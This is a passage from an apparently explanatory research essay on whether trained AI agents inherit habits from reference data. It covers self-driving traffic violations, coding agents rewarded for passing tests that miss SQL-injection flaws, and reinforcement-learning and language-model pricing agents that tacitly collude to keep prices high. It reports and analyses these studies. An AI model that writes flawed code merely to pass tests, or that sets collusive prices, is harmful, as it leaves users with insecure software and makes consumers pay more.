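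Cars are unlikely to have learned other violations from people, because drivers rarely commit them. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records an investigation, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD, including running red lights. Carrier Management (2025) counts 58 reports, 14 of them involving crashes, and adds that some cars drove against the direction of travel while changing lanes. Few people do that habitually, so a failure to perceive the road correctly seems a more likely explanation. Imitation may still contribute to the red-light cases, since some people do run lights that have just changed.

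### Insecure code

Coding agents are in some ways a cleaner case than cars. They usually start from a language model pretrained on code that people wrote, and developers often reward them for passing tests. Suppose a website looks up customers in a database. A careless programmer pastes whatever the visitor types into the database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets an attacker type their own command and read everyone's records. The safe version keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. Both versions find the right customer when the visitor types an ordinary name, so both pass tests that use only ordinary names.

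When the tests don't detect a flaw, the reward is the same for the safe and unsafe versions, so the trained agent should write the unsafe version as often as its reference does. If adding an attack to the tests makes the unsafe version lose one point, the best anchored policy at β = 0.04 almost never writes it. Flaws that the tests still don't detect would stay as common as before.

Comparing the rate of flaws in human and model-written code can't confirm this prediction alone. Equal rates could mean that the model inherited people's flaws, or that some tasks are hard for everyone. A higher rate in the model's code might come from missing context, such as not knowing which inputs an attacker controls. The comparison should therefore use the same tasks for both and record which flaws people and the model introduce in each task. Mistakes that people also make in the same places are more likely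 to have been learned from them than, for example, calls to functions that don't exist.

How often people take unsafe shortcuts also depends on the surrounding code. In a project full of unsafe database commands, the next command a person writes will probably be unsafe too, so a model that accurately predicts human code will probably write an unsafe one. An agent could therefore look careful on short, self-contained exercises and still add flaws to an old, badly written project.

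A developer could test whether training on human code causes the flaws by training two reference models on the same code, but replacing the unsafe commands with safe equivalents in one model's copy. Deleting the unsafe programs instead would also remove many examples of how to use a database, which could make the agent worse for a different reason. The developer would then give both models the same reinforcement learning. If a flaw is inherited, its odds should differ between the two trained agents by the same factor as between the two reference models.

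## Can pricing algorithms collude with no example to copy?

They can in simulated markets. Pricing programs that start with no price history often learn to charge well above the competitive price. Many also learn to respond to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. So a high price from an anchored agent is weak evidence that the agent inherited it, because the agent might have learned the same price from the reward alone.

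### How Q-learning sets prices

Many of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values. Each row of the table is a state, here the prices that the firms charged in the last round. Each column is a price that the firm could charge next. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from charging price *a* in state *s* and then pricing as well as possible in later rounds, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

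$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *r* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the new state, and δ is the present value of a unit of profit in the next round. The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate. With α at 0.15, an estimate of 5 moves to 5.15 when the new result implies a value of 6.

The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random to test what other prices earn. It experiments constantly at first and gradually stops. The program has no reference policy, and so no penalty for departing from one.

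Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a simulated market. Each firm's product costs 1 to make, and the firms set their prices at the same time. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and firm 2's share has the same form. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. Replacing 0.25 with a smaller number would make customers switch more readily to the cheaper product. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives the two benchmarks for this market: a competitive price of 1.4729 and a monopoly price of 1.9250. Each firm earns about 0.223 per round at the first and 0.337 at the second.

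The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. Two firms with 15 prices each make 225 states, so each table had 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly the programs' experimentation declined, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, taking an average of 850,000 rounds when both settings were at their midpoints.

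The outcome measure was profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all the settings, and 85% in the one examined most closely.

### What happens after a price cut

High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn. To check, Calvano and colleagues let each pair settle, then overrode one program for a single round, making it charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other program cut its price in response. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Both programs then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds.

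In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price earned less discounted profit than if it had not. The permanent price war in the bakery example never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments keep producing price cuts during training, so programs that responded to a cut with a permanent price war would soon be stuck at low prices.

The high prices mostly disappeared when punishment couldn't work. The profit gain was small if the programs had no memory of the last round, and only 16% if a unit of profit in the next round was worth just 0.35 now. Even a competitive pair could score about 12%, because the 15 available prices didn't include the exact competitive one. More competition weakened collusion but didn't end it. The gain was 64% with three firms, 56% with four, and below 60% when a rival entered and left the market at random.

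It is less certain that the programs were punishing price cuts. Banerjee cites work by Epivent and Lambin showing that standard Q-learning programs also cut their prices after a rival *raises* its price. A firm trying to keep prices high has no reason to do that, so some of the apparent punishment may be a general reaction to unfamiliar prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that after a small forced cut, both programs went on to charge even less, so they weren't simply drifting back to the prices they had settled on. But this doesn't show that the reaction is specific to price cuts.

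Banerjee's own programs, which estimate values with neural networks, did lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase. They charged 1.65 on average. However, they chose among six moves defined relative to the rival's current price, two of which followed it upwards, so the design made these responses easy to learn.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the threat of punishment keeps prices up. Banerjee changed the market so that a seller who cut its price deeply enough won a guaranteed block of customers for a while. The programs had the same information and the same six moves as before. The deep cut, previously unprofitable, became profitable, and the programs' average price fell from 11.75% to 6.23% above the competitive price.

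### A random start is not a neutral one

Calvano and colleagues' programs had no example to copy, but they began by picking prices at random from a range the researchers chose. Prices in that range average about 1.70, well above the competitive price. The researchers also set the initial values in each program's table as if its rival priced at random.

As a check, they filled the starting tables with the values that would be correct against a rival that always charged the competitive price. The profit gain was lower than with most other starting tables, but still well above 70%. They also extended the price range down to just below cost, and the gain remained above 60%. So these programs can learn to collude without starting from high prices.

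An anchor to competitive prices would not necessarily fail too. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, random experiments alone updated each entry about 20 times, after which the starting value made up only about 3% of the estimate. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies throughout training.

### Petrol stations and online sellers

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses prices for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. The data don't show which stations used the software, so the paper infers adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four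 weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them from mid-2017.

Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's decision doesn't depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. Stations with no rival in their postcode saw no significant change.

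In postcodes with two stations, margins were 3.2 cents per litre (38%) higher if both had adopted the software, and no higher if only one had. The rise began about a year after both adopted it. By then, each station had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. If the software had only helped stations predict demand or costs, a station without local rivals should have benefited as well.

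The size of the effect varies between accounts of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a later version that used four signs of adoption and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by roughly 15% overall, and by almost 40% in markets where all two or three stations had adopted. The Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Ershov, MSI (2024), gives 30% rather than almost 40%. The published paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern as the draft, with margins in two- and three-station markets rising only if every station adopted.

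The petrol stations' software may have had an example to copy, however. According to Clark and Ershov, this kind of software first trains on past prices, sales and costs. Germany had required stations to report price changes in real time since 2013 because its regulators were worried about tacit collusion, so the price history may already have contained some. Simple copying would have left margins unchanged, and it can't easily explain a rise that began a year after stations adopted the software. But if the reward favoured a habit that appeared occasionally in the old data, training could have made it more common. The study can't distinguish this from collusion that the software learned without an example.

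High prices can also come from strategies designed by the companies that sell pricing tools. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studied merchants on Amazon who began using tools that automatically adjust their prices. At first the tools intensified competition, with adopters cutting their prices by 16.93% and market prices falling by 9.67%. The companies selling the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

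People designed these strategies, much as Tesla's engineers programmed the first rolling stops, so changing the price history would not remove them. They were still rare in Musolff's data, but a model in the paper implies that they could spread, and that a market's average price over a full cycle would then equal the monopoly price.

### Would the simulated collusion survive in a real market?

Speed is the most obvious problem. German petrol prices changed about once an hour, and at that rate 850,000 price changes would take 97 years. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argued that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms and avoid many of the practical difficulties of machine learning. He concluded that self-taught collusion in real markets was not yet likely.

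Algorithms that learn faster have since weakened the objection about speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic in the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Soft actor-critic is a more modern algorithm that uses neural networks and can charge any price within a range. Some pairs learned within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices, to sustain high prices through punishments.

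Soft actor-critic also resembles anchored training, because it limits the policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution over prices. The reference policy in effect picks prices at random, so it has no incumbent norm to pass on.

The collusion was less reliable than in the older experiment. The average profit gain across Frick's 100 runs was about 30%, below the 40% that Frick gives for uniform pricing. A forced price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. That share is hard to interpret on its own, because it was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and a cut could add little profit. Profitable cuts typically added only hundredths of a percent to profit, so a rival would have little reason to make one.

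Frick mentions in passing that the PPO algorithm reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices. It did this by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Customers would pay just as much as under collusion, but a competitor could undercut the program and it would not respond. The firm using it would probably notice the lost sales and replace it.

Firms could also train their programs in simulation before using them, so slow learning would be less of an obstacle. But a program trained with one partner may not collude with another. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Because the programs were still learning, most of that loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

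Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion broke down more completely when they stopped the learning before pairing programs from separate sessions. It consistently vanished, and the programs mostly charged competitive prices, because each had adapted too closely to its training partner's behaviour. Collusion returned when the programs kept learning, but only after more rounds than would probably be practical for a firm in a real market.

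When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, collusion did survive new partners in some settings. With less information, the programs had to learn simpler patterns that worked with more partners. Anchoring agents to a common price history might have a similar effect, since separately trained agents would share the same habits before they met. If so, inherited collusion would survive the move to a real market better than newly learned collusion does, but these experiments don't test that.

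The sophistication of a learning algorithm also affects how far prices rise above the competitive level, according to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes cited in Assad and colleagues' draft. But according to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), programs that also choose how much to spend on advertising can settle on prices below the competitive level when shoppers find it costly to search.

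### High prices without watching rivals

Pricing programs can arrive at high prices without data on their rivals' prices, although they need that data to punish a rival. Suppose each of the two bakeries can charge only £4 or £5.50. If their prices differ, the cheaper bakery earns £225 a day and the more expensive one earns £135. Each bakery uses a program that records only its own price and profit.

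If both programs follow the same fixed procedure, they try the same price each day. Each bakery then earns £202.50 a day at £5.50 and £180 at £4, so both programs settle on £5.50. If the programs instead experiment at random and independently, their records include days when the prices differed. A price of £4 earns more than £5.50 whatever the other bakery charges, so its average earnings eventually become higher.

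Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove results of this kind for a general two-price game of the same form. Two identical programs with no randomness always end up at the high price. Programs that keep experimenting at random never stay there in the long run. If the random experiments die out, as they do in most practical designs, whether the programs end up at the high price depends on which prices they happened to try together. Customers can't tell this high-price outcome from tacit collusion, but it isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense because neither program predicts anything about a rival.

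Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined a more realistic market, where sellers can choose any price within a range and demand fluctuates randomly. The sellers estimate demand from past sales, then charge the price that looks best for the next round, plus a small random variation. When every seller ignores its rivals' prices and the variation fades, prices can settle almost anywhere between competitive and collusive levels. When the variation persists, prices converge on the competitive level, but the constant variation reduces every seller's revenue.

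Sellers who include rivals' prices in their estimates earn more than sellers who don't, and a market made up entirely of them reaches the competitive price. A firm therefore can't count on ignoring rivals' prices to raise its profits. This doesn't contradict Calvano and colleagues, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers consider only the next round's revenue and so have no reason to pass up a profitable price cut today.

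### How to tell inherited collusion from new collusion

To find out whether an anchored agent inherited its high prices, researchers should vary the reference data while keeping the reward and the market fixed. They could use Calvano and colleagues' market to generate two price histories, one collusive and one competitive, with the same costs and demand. They would fit a reference policy to each history, then train one agent anchored to each policy, using the same anchor strength. Both agents should start from the same initial policy so that only the anchor differs. In several of the language-model experiments described earlier, the starting point differed too.

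Suppose the collusive reference charges a high price 90% of the time and the competitive one 10%. Their odds of charging it differ by a factor of 81, and under the odds rule the trained agents' odds will differ by the same factor. If the high price earns 2β more than the low one, the agent anchored to the collusive reference charges it about 99% of the time and the other agent about 45%, so the history makes a large difference. If it earns 10β more, both agents charge it more than 99.9% of the time. Replacing the collusive history would then barely help customers, because the reward would lead the agent to charge the high price anyway.

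The comparison works only if both agents face the same reward gap, and in a market that gap depends on the rival. A rival that follows a fixed script keeps the gap constant. If the rival is also learning, a change in an agent's history changes what the rival learns, which then changes the agent's reward. Researchers could study that effect separately once they know the result against a scripted rival.

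None of the pricing experiments discussed here trains agents on collusive and competitive histories in this way. Calvano and colleagues came closest by using competitive starting tables, but they changed only the starting point and included no anchor.

A good version of the test would use two collusive histories, one with occasional price wars and one without, because a long run of stable high prices doesn't show how firms respond to a price cut. After training, the researchers would force a price cut and watch the response. An agent that keeps charging the high price has copied only the price, and a rival can take its customers. If agents start a temporary price war only when their history contained some, they have also inherited the practice of punishing price cuts, which helps keep prices high.

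## Do language models bring a habit of high pricing from their training?

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of markets, but a language model's training data includes business textbooks, news stories about price wars and advice on when to match a competitor. A pricing agent built on a language model could therefore have learned the incumbents' norms before its first sale. If a developer trains that agent further, the original model will usually be the reference it is anchored to.

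The evidence suggests that language models inherit ideas about pricing from their training more than a particular price. They often charge well above the competitive price without being asked to collude, but the same model can charge close to that price when given different information.

### Two agents told to maximise profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two language-model agents in the simulated market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In each of a run's 300 rounds, each agent received its cost, both firms' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could communicate only through their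 prices, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was also a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

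Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 21 times with each prompt, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The wording seems to have changed how the agents used information they already had. The second prompt includes a fact about demand that the first leaves out, but when agents with the first prompt were asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more, all 20 answers were yes.

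The result has held up only partly in other models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 another 21 times with the first prompt. Its price averaged 1.79, and its profit was 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. So the prompt's wording affected prices in DeepSeek's model too, but unlike in the original experiment, prices were high only with the first prompt.

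### Implanting a worry about price wars

The agents may have set high prices to avoid price wars, judging from their notes. Fish and colleagues split the notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automated measure, 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first prompt.

Notes can be a poor guide to what drives a model's decisions, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect prices. They call the method implantation:

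1. They took a finished run and reset it to the start of one of rounds 2 to 13.
2. They deleted one agent's notes and inserted a single sentence in their place, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
3. They left the price history unchanged and had the agent set its price for that round.
4. They compared this price with the one the agent had set in the same round of the original run.

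The 3,024 comparisons covered three such sentences, 42 runs, two agents per run and 12 rounds. The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Fish and colleagues also implanted sentences in favour of undercutting, and the price fell by 0.038. Both experiments made the same deletions from the agent's other notes in the same rounds, so the difference of 0.077 between the two results must come from the content of the implanted sentences. This is good evidence that a worry about price wars in an agent's notes makes the agent charge more.

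It is harder to say how much of the overall price increase comes from this worry, because the experiment measured one price at a time, early in each run, and fewer than 0.3% of the agents' own sentences mentioned price wars. The implants raised prices by 0.058 under the second prompt but only 0.020 under the first. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their notes didn't mention price wars. These agents' prices may also have had less room to rise because they were already high.

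The agents may also be keeping prices high to avoid a punishment that would never come. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, more so under the first prompt, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that prices move together even without punishment. In this market, a firm that cares only about the current round should still respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 29–44% as large.

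Their own test copies a running market, forces one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compares the rival's behaviour there with its behaviour in the original. Only one of nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' set-up, punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

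### The same model with different information

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that a model doesn't charge high prices however a firm uses it, as it should if it had a fixed habit of doing so. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and compared two ways of deploying it. In the first, which follows Fish and colleagues, the model sees the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and chooses one price every round. In the second, it sees only a summary of how its own prices have performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds it assigns probabilities to 21 possible prices, and a program then draws prices using those probabilities.

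They tried both in a harsher market, where the firms' products are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Two agents of the first kind kept prices high, leaving consumers with 15% of the total gains from trade. Two agents of the second kind soon cut their prices to about the competitive level, leaving consumers with 95%.

The two deployments differ in several features, so Bichler and colleagues returned to the original market and changed one at a time, with five runs for each version. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and doing both lowered it further. With all the changes together, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The information the models received mattered much more than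 the form of their answer, although individual runs varied widely.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories and their rival's prices, they discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes, in terms such as avoiding price wars or restoring a high price. When they saw summaries without the rival's prices, they did so in only 3–6%, and most of their notes were about which of their own prices had led to good sales.

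These results rule out a fixed habit of charging near the monopoly price, at least in this model, but not a conditional habit such as "don't undercut a competitor you can see". The odds rule allows for a conditional habit because prevalence can differ between situations, and the information an agent receives is part of its situation. A reference could price high nearly always when the rival's price is visible and rarely otherwise. However, an agent that worked out its strategy from scratch would also behave differently without its rival's prices, since it couldn't see how the rival reacts.

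Hiding the rival's prices doesn't always keep prices low, either. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that couldn't see its rival's price with one that could. The agent that could see prices kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and both agents' prices stayed well above the competitive level.

### Models differ widely in the same market

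Developers train most large models on broadly similar web text, so a habit that came from common business advice should appear in most of them. Lee and Park (*Faithful yet Collusive*, 2026) tested nine models in markets where every firm used the same model. The table gives profit gain averaged over two prompts, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
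|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −82% | −68% |
| Gemma 9B | −89% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | −59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% |

A negative figure means that the firms earned less than they would under competition, either because their prices were too low or because they were so high that customers left. Llama's gain of −220% means that its firms lost money, so they must often have sold below cost. In the three-firm runs that Lee and Park plot, Llama again priced below cost, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model settled at about cost.

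Adding one sentence to the prompt could also reverse a model's behaviour. Qwen-2.5 14B earned a gain of 25% in two-firm markets when told only to maximise long-run profit, and −84% when also told that lowering its price might attract customers.

The wide spread is evidence against a habit that every model absorbs from the same texts, but differences in the models' ability weaken that evidence. Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. A model that can't find a profitable price on its own may undercut a rival by mistake, whatever pricing habit it learned from its training data. The three proprietary models in Lee and Park's comparison all priced above the competitive level, and they are probably also the most capable.

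In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied four inexpensive models from different companies, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market had four firms and lasted 200 rounds, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. For each model, the final prices and profit gains in the table come from markets where all four firms used that model, while the opening prices and notes come from every market where it appeared.

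| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit gain | Notes mentioning a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 26% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 53% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 4% |

In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. The model's low profit therefore doesn't reflect competition.

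The last column fits poorly with the idea that worry about price wars explains high prices everywhere. Claude earned the most, and price wars hardly ever came up in its notes. DeepSeek had the lowest prices, and price wars came up in more than half of its notes. DeepSeek's firms often undercut each other by a cent, so many of those notes may just describe the undercutting.

Lee also mixed the models. Two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached a profit gain of 92%, more than either model achieved alone. Gemini with DeepSeek reached 73%, above the two models' separate average of 48%, but Claude with DeepSeek reached 33%, below their average of 52%. When each firm used a different company's model, the gain was 2%. Most of these differences from the single-model averages are not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

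Lee's explanation is that Gemini opens high and soon stops adjusting, so markets with enough Gemini firms settle at a higher price. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. As in Tran and Yu's tests, high prices persisted with little punishment for undercutting. Gemini also gained less from the high prices than its partners did. In the markets they shared, Gemini charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%.

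### Where could an aversion to price wars come from?

Fish and colleagues say that no one yet knows what in a model's training causes it to avoid price wars, because researchers can't reliably trace an output to particular training documents. They suggest that academic papers and legal cases about collusion could influence how models set prices. If so, each new antitrust case would add to the material from which models learn to avoid price wars.

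The inheritance explanation is that models price high because they repeat what business writing recommends. Standard management advice warns that price cuts end in ruinous price wars, and some managers seem to believe it. Fish and colleagues discuss a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how profitable it would be.

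The same study also suggests that a capable agent can instead work this out for itself. The prompt asks for long-run profit, and the price history shows a rival that can respond. An agent that understood the bakeries' position, for example, would keep its price high without any advice. Q-learning programs reach similar prices without any text.

The first round of each market helps to separate the two explanations, because the models have no history to reason from. In Lee's experiment, Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, in 220 cases each. Both prices are above the monopoly price, and they must come from the models' training, the prompt or both. The prompt gave a cost of 1.00 and allowed prices from 0 to 5, so Claude's opening price is the midpoint of the range and Gemini's is three times cost. These look more like rules of thumb than attempts to avoid a price war.

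The later behaviour of some Gemini markets is better evidence of an inherited idea. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the firms settled at 3.00, the price they had opened with, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit. Any of them could have earned more by cutting its price, but in their notes the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. They seem to have applied a familiar story about cooperation to a market it didn't fit, instead of working from their profits. With more reasoning, the same model might have noticed the mistake.

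Tran and Yu found another sign of imported rules when they changed the currency. If all costs and values are ten times larger, a sound strategy charges ten times as much, so its price stays in the same place relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. The prompted model Qwen3-8B instead went from pricing well above the monopoly level to pricing just below it. Part of its pricing therefore came from a preference for certain numbers, which neither a fear of price wars nor sound reasoning would explain.

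Both explanations could be true of the same agent. A model may learn from its training to believe that price cuts start price wars, then combine that belief with its profit goal and the history it is given. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, because it accounts for the effect of a single implanted sentence, the importance of seeing the rival's prices, and agents that fear a punishment their rivals never carry out.

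Training after pretraining could also be responsible. Lee and Park suspect that differences in training or alignment procedures explain why some models collude more than others. People who compare chatbot answers probably see few questions about pricing strategy. If their ratings favour no particular strategy, the odds rule predicts that a model will keep whatever inclination it had after pretraining. If they prefer cautious and cooperative advice in general, training could strengthen a weak aversion to price wars. The experiments described here tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

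A developer with access to every stage of a model's training could compare the versions. Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would suit this. If the pretrained version already avoids undercutting, the habit probably comes from web text. If the habit first appears after fine-tuning or preference training, the example answers or the raters are more likely sources. Removing warnings about price wars from the training data and retraining the model would be a more direct test, but much more expensive.

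Researchers could also easily test finished models by disguising the market. They would keep the profits the same but describe the choices as settings on a machine, with no mention of firms, prices or customers. An agent that reasons from profits should choose much as before. If an agent instead undercuts more often in the disguised version, its restraint in the original probably depended on associations with business language.

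### Does training for profit remove the habit?

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by rewarding them for the profits they earned, with no penalty for departing from the original model. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B charged about 7.40 on average in a market with a monopoly price of 1.92, and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. After 50 rounds of training against copies of itself, it charged roughly the competitive price.

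What the model learned depended on the rival it trained against. Against a rival that always copied its last price, the model learned to charge about the monopoly price but not to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. When the researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both kinds of pair could earn the same cartel-level profits. So the original model's pricing did not determine how it priced after training, and it could have learned to charge high prices during training.

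The original model did limit which strategies the models could learn in training. Against the undercutting rival, a temporary price war would have been profitable because it deterred further cuts, but none of the language models learned to start one because they almost never tried. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the model learned them, though in three of four runs it used them only in situations similar to the forced ones.

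An anchor to the original model would add to this limit by penalising the rare responses that training needs to explore. It would not necessarily preserve a high price. Qwen's original price was so unprofitable that the reward would move the model away from it despite a weak anchor. But if a model starts near the monopoly price and its rivals match its prices, the reward also favours the high price, and training would strengthen the habit with or without an anchor.

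## What happens when competitors' agents share the same anchor?

Agents that share an anchor can keep each other's prices high without threats or punishment. An agent loses less profit by charging a high price when its rival does the same, so each firm's anchor reduces what the other firm's agent loses by staying near the reference. How far prices rise depends heavily on the strength of the anchor. If one language model advises both firms, their prices may also move together, and retraining the model on the results can turn a mild leaning towards high prices into a lasting one.

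### Two firms and two prices

In this invented example, two firms compete in the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but each can charge only the competitive price (1.47) or the monopoly price (1.92), the two benchmarks Banerjee gives. The table shows a firm's profit per round.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prices high | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Firm prices low | 0.368 | 0.223 |

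The low price earns more whatever the rival does. Each agent maximises the profit from a single round and sees no past prices, so neither can punish the other for a price cut. Without anchors, both agents would always price low.

Now anchor both agents to a reference that prices high with probability *p*. If the rival prices high with probability *q*, the reward gap between the high and low price is

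$$\Delta(q) = q(0.337-0.368) + (1-q)(0.118-0.223) = 0.074q - 0.105$$

The gap is always negative, but it shrinks from −0.105 against a rival that always prices low to −0.031 against one that always prices high. The firms are identical, so in equilibrium the odds rule must return the same *q* for each agent that it assumes for the rival:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{0.074q - 0.105}{\beta}$$

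When the reference chooses a high price 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the solution is to choose a high price 85.6% of the time. At that rate the gap is −0.042, which lowers the odds of a high price only from 9 to 1 to 5.9 to 1. The table gives this result and two others.

| Reference prices high | β | Agents price high | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 85.6% | 0.311 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 5.5% | 0.225 |
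| 50% | 0.1 | 30.5% | 0.242 |

In the first case, the firms' profits are 78% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although neither agent considers the future. Making the anchor one-fifth as strong removes nearly all of that gain.

Most of the effect comes from each agent's own anchor. Against an unanchored rival that always prices low, an agent with the 90% reference and β at 0.1 would still price high 76% of the time. The rival's anchor adds the remaining 10 points. The rival's anchor affects profits much more, because without it the anchored firm would earn only 0.143 while the rival would earn 0.333.

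This kind of collusion is fragile because either firm could raise its profit from 0.311 to 0.333 by removing its anchor, and the other firm's agent would not retaliate. If both firms removed their anchors, each would earn 0.223. The high prices last only while the firms have some other reason to keep their anchors, such as protecting against a flawed reward or having bought a finished model whose training they can't change.

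A weak anchor can still keep prices high if the reference almost always prices high. When the reference prices high 99.9% of the time and β is 0.01, the equation has two stable solutions. Agents price high about 97% of the time in one and about 3% of the time in the other. Agents that start as copies of the reference stay at the high-price solution, while agents with the same anchor that start with low prices stay at the low-price one.

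### Shared anchors in Diplomacy

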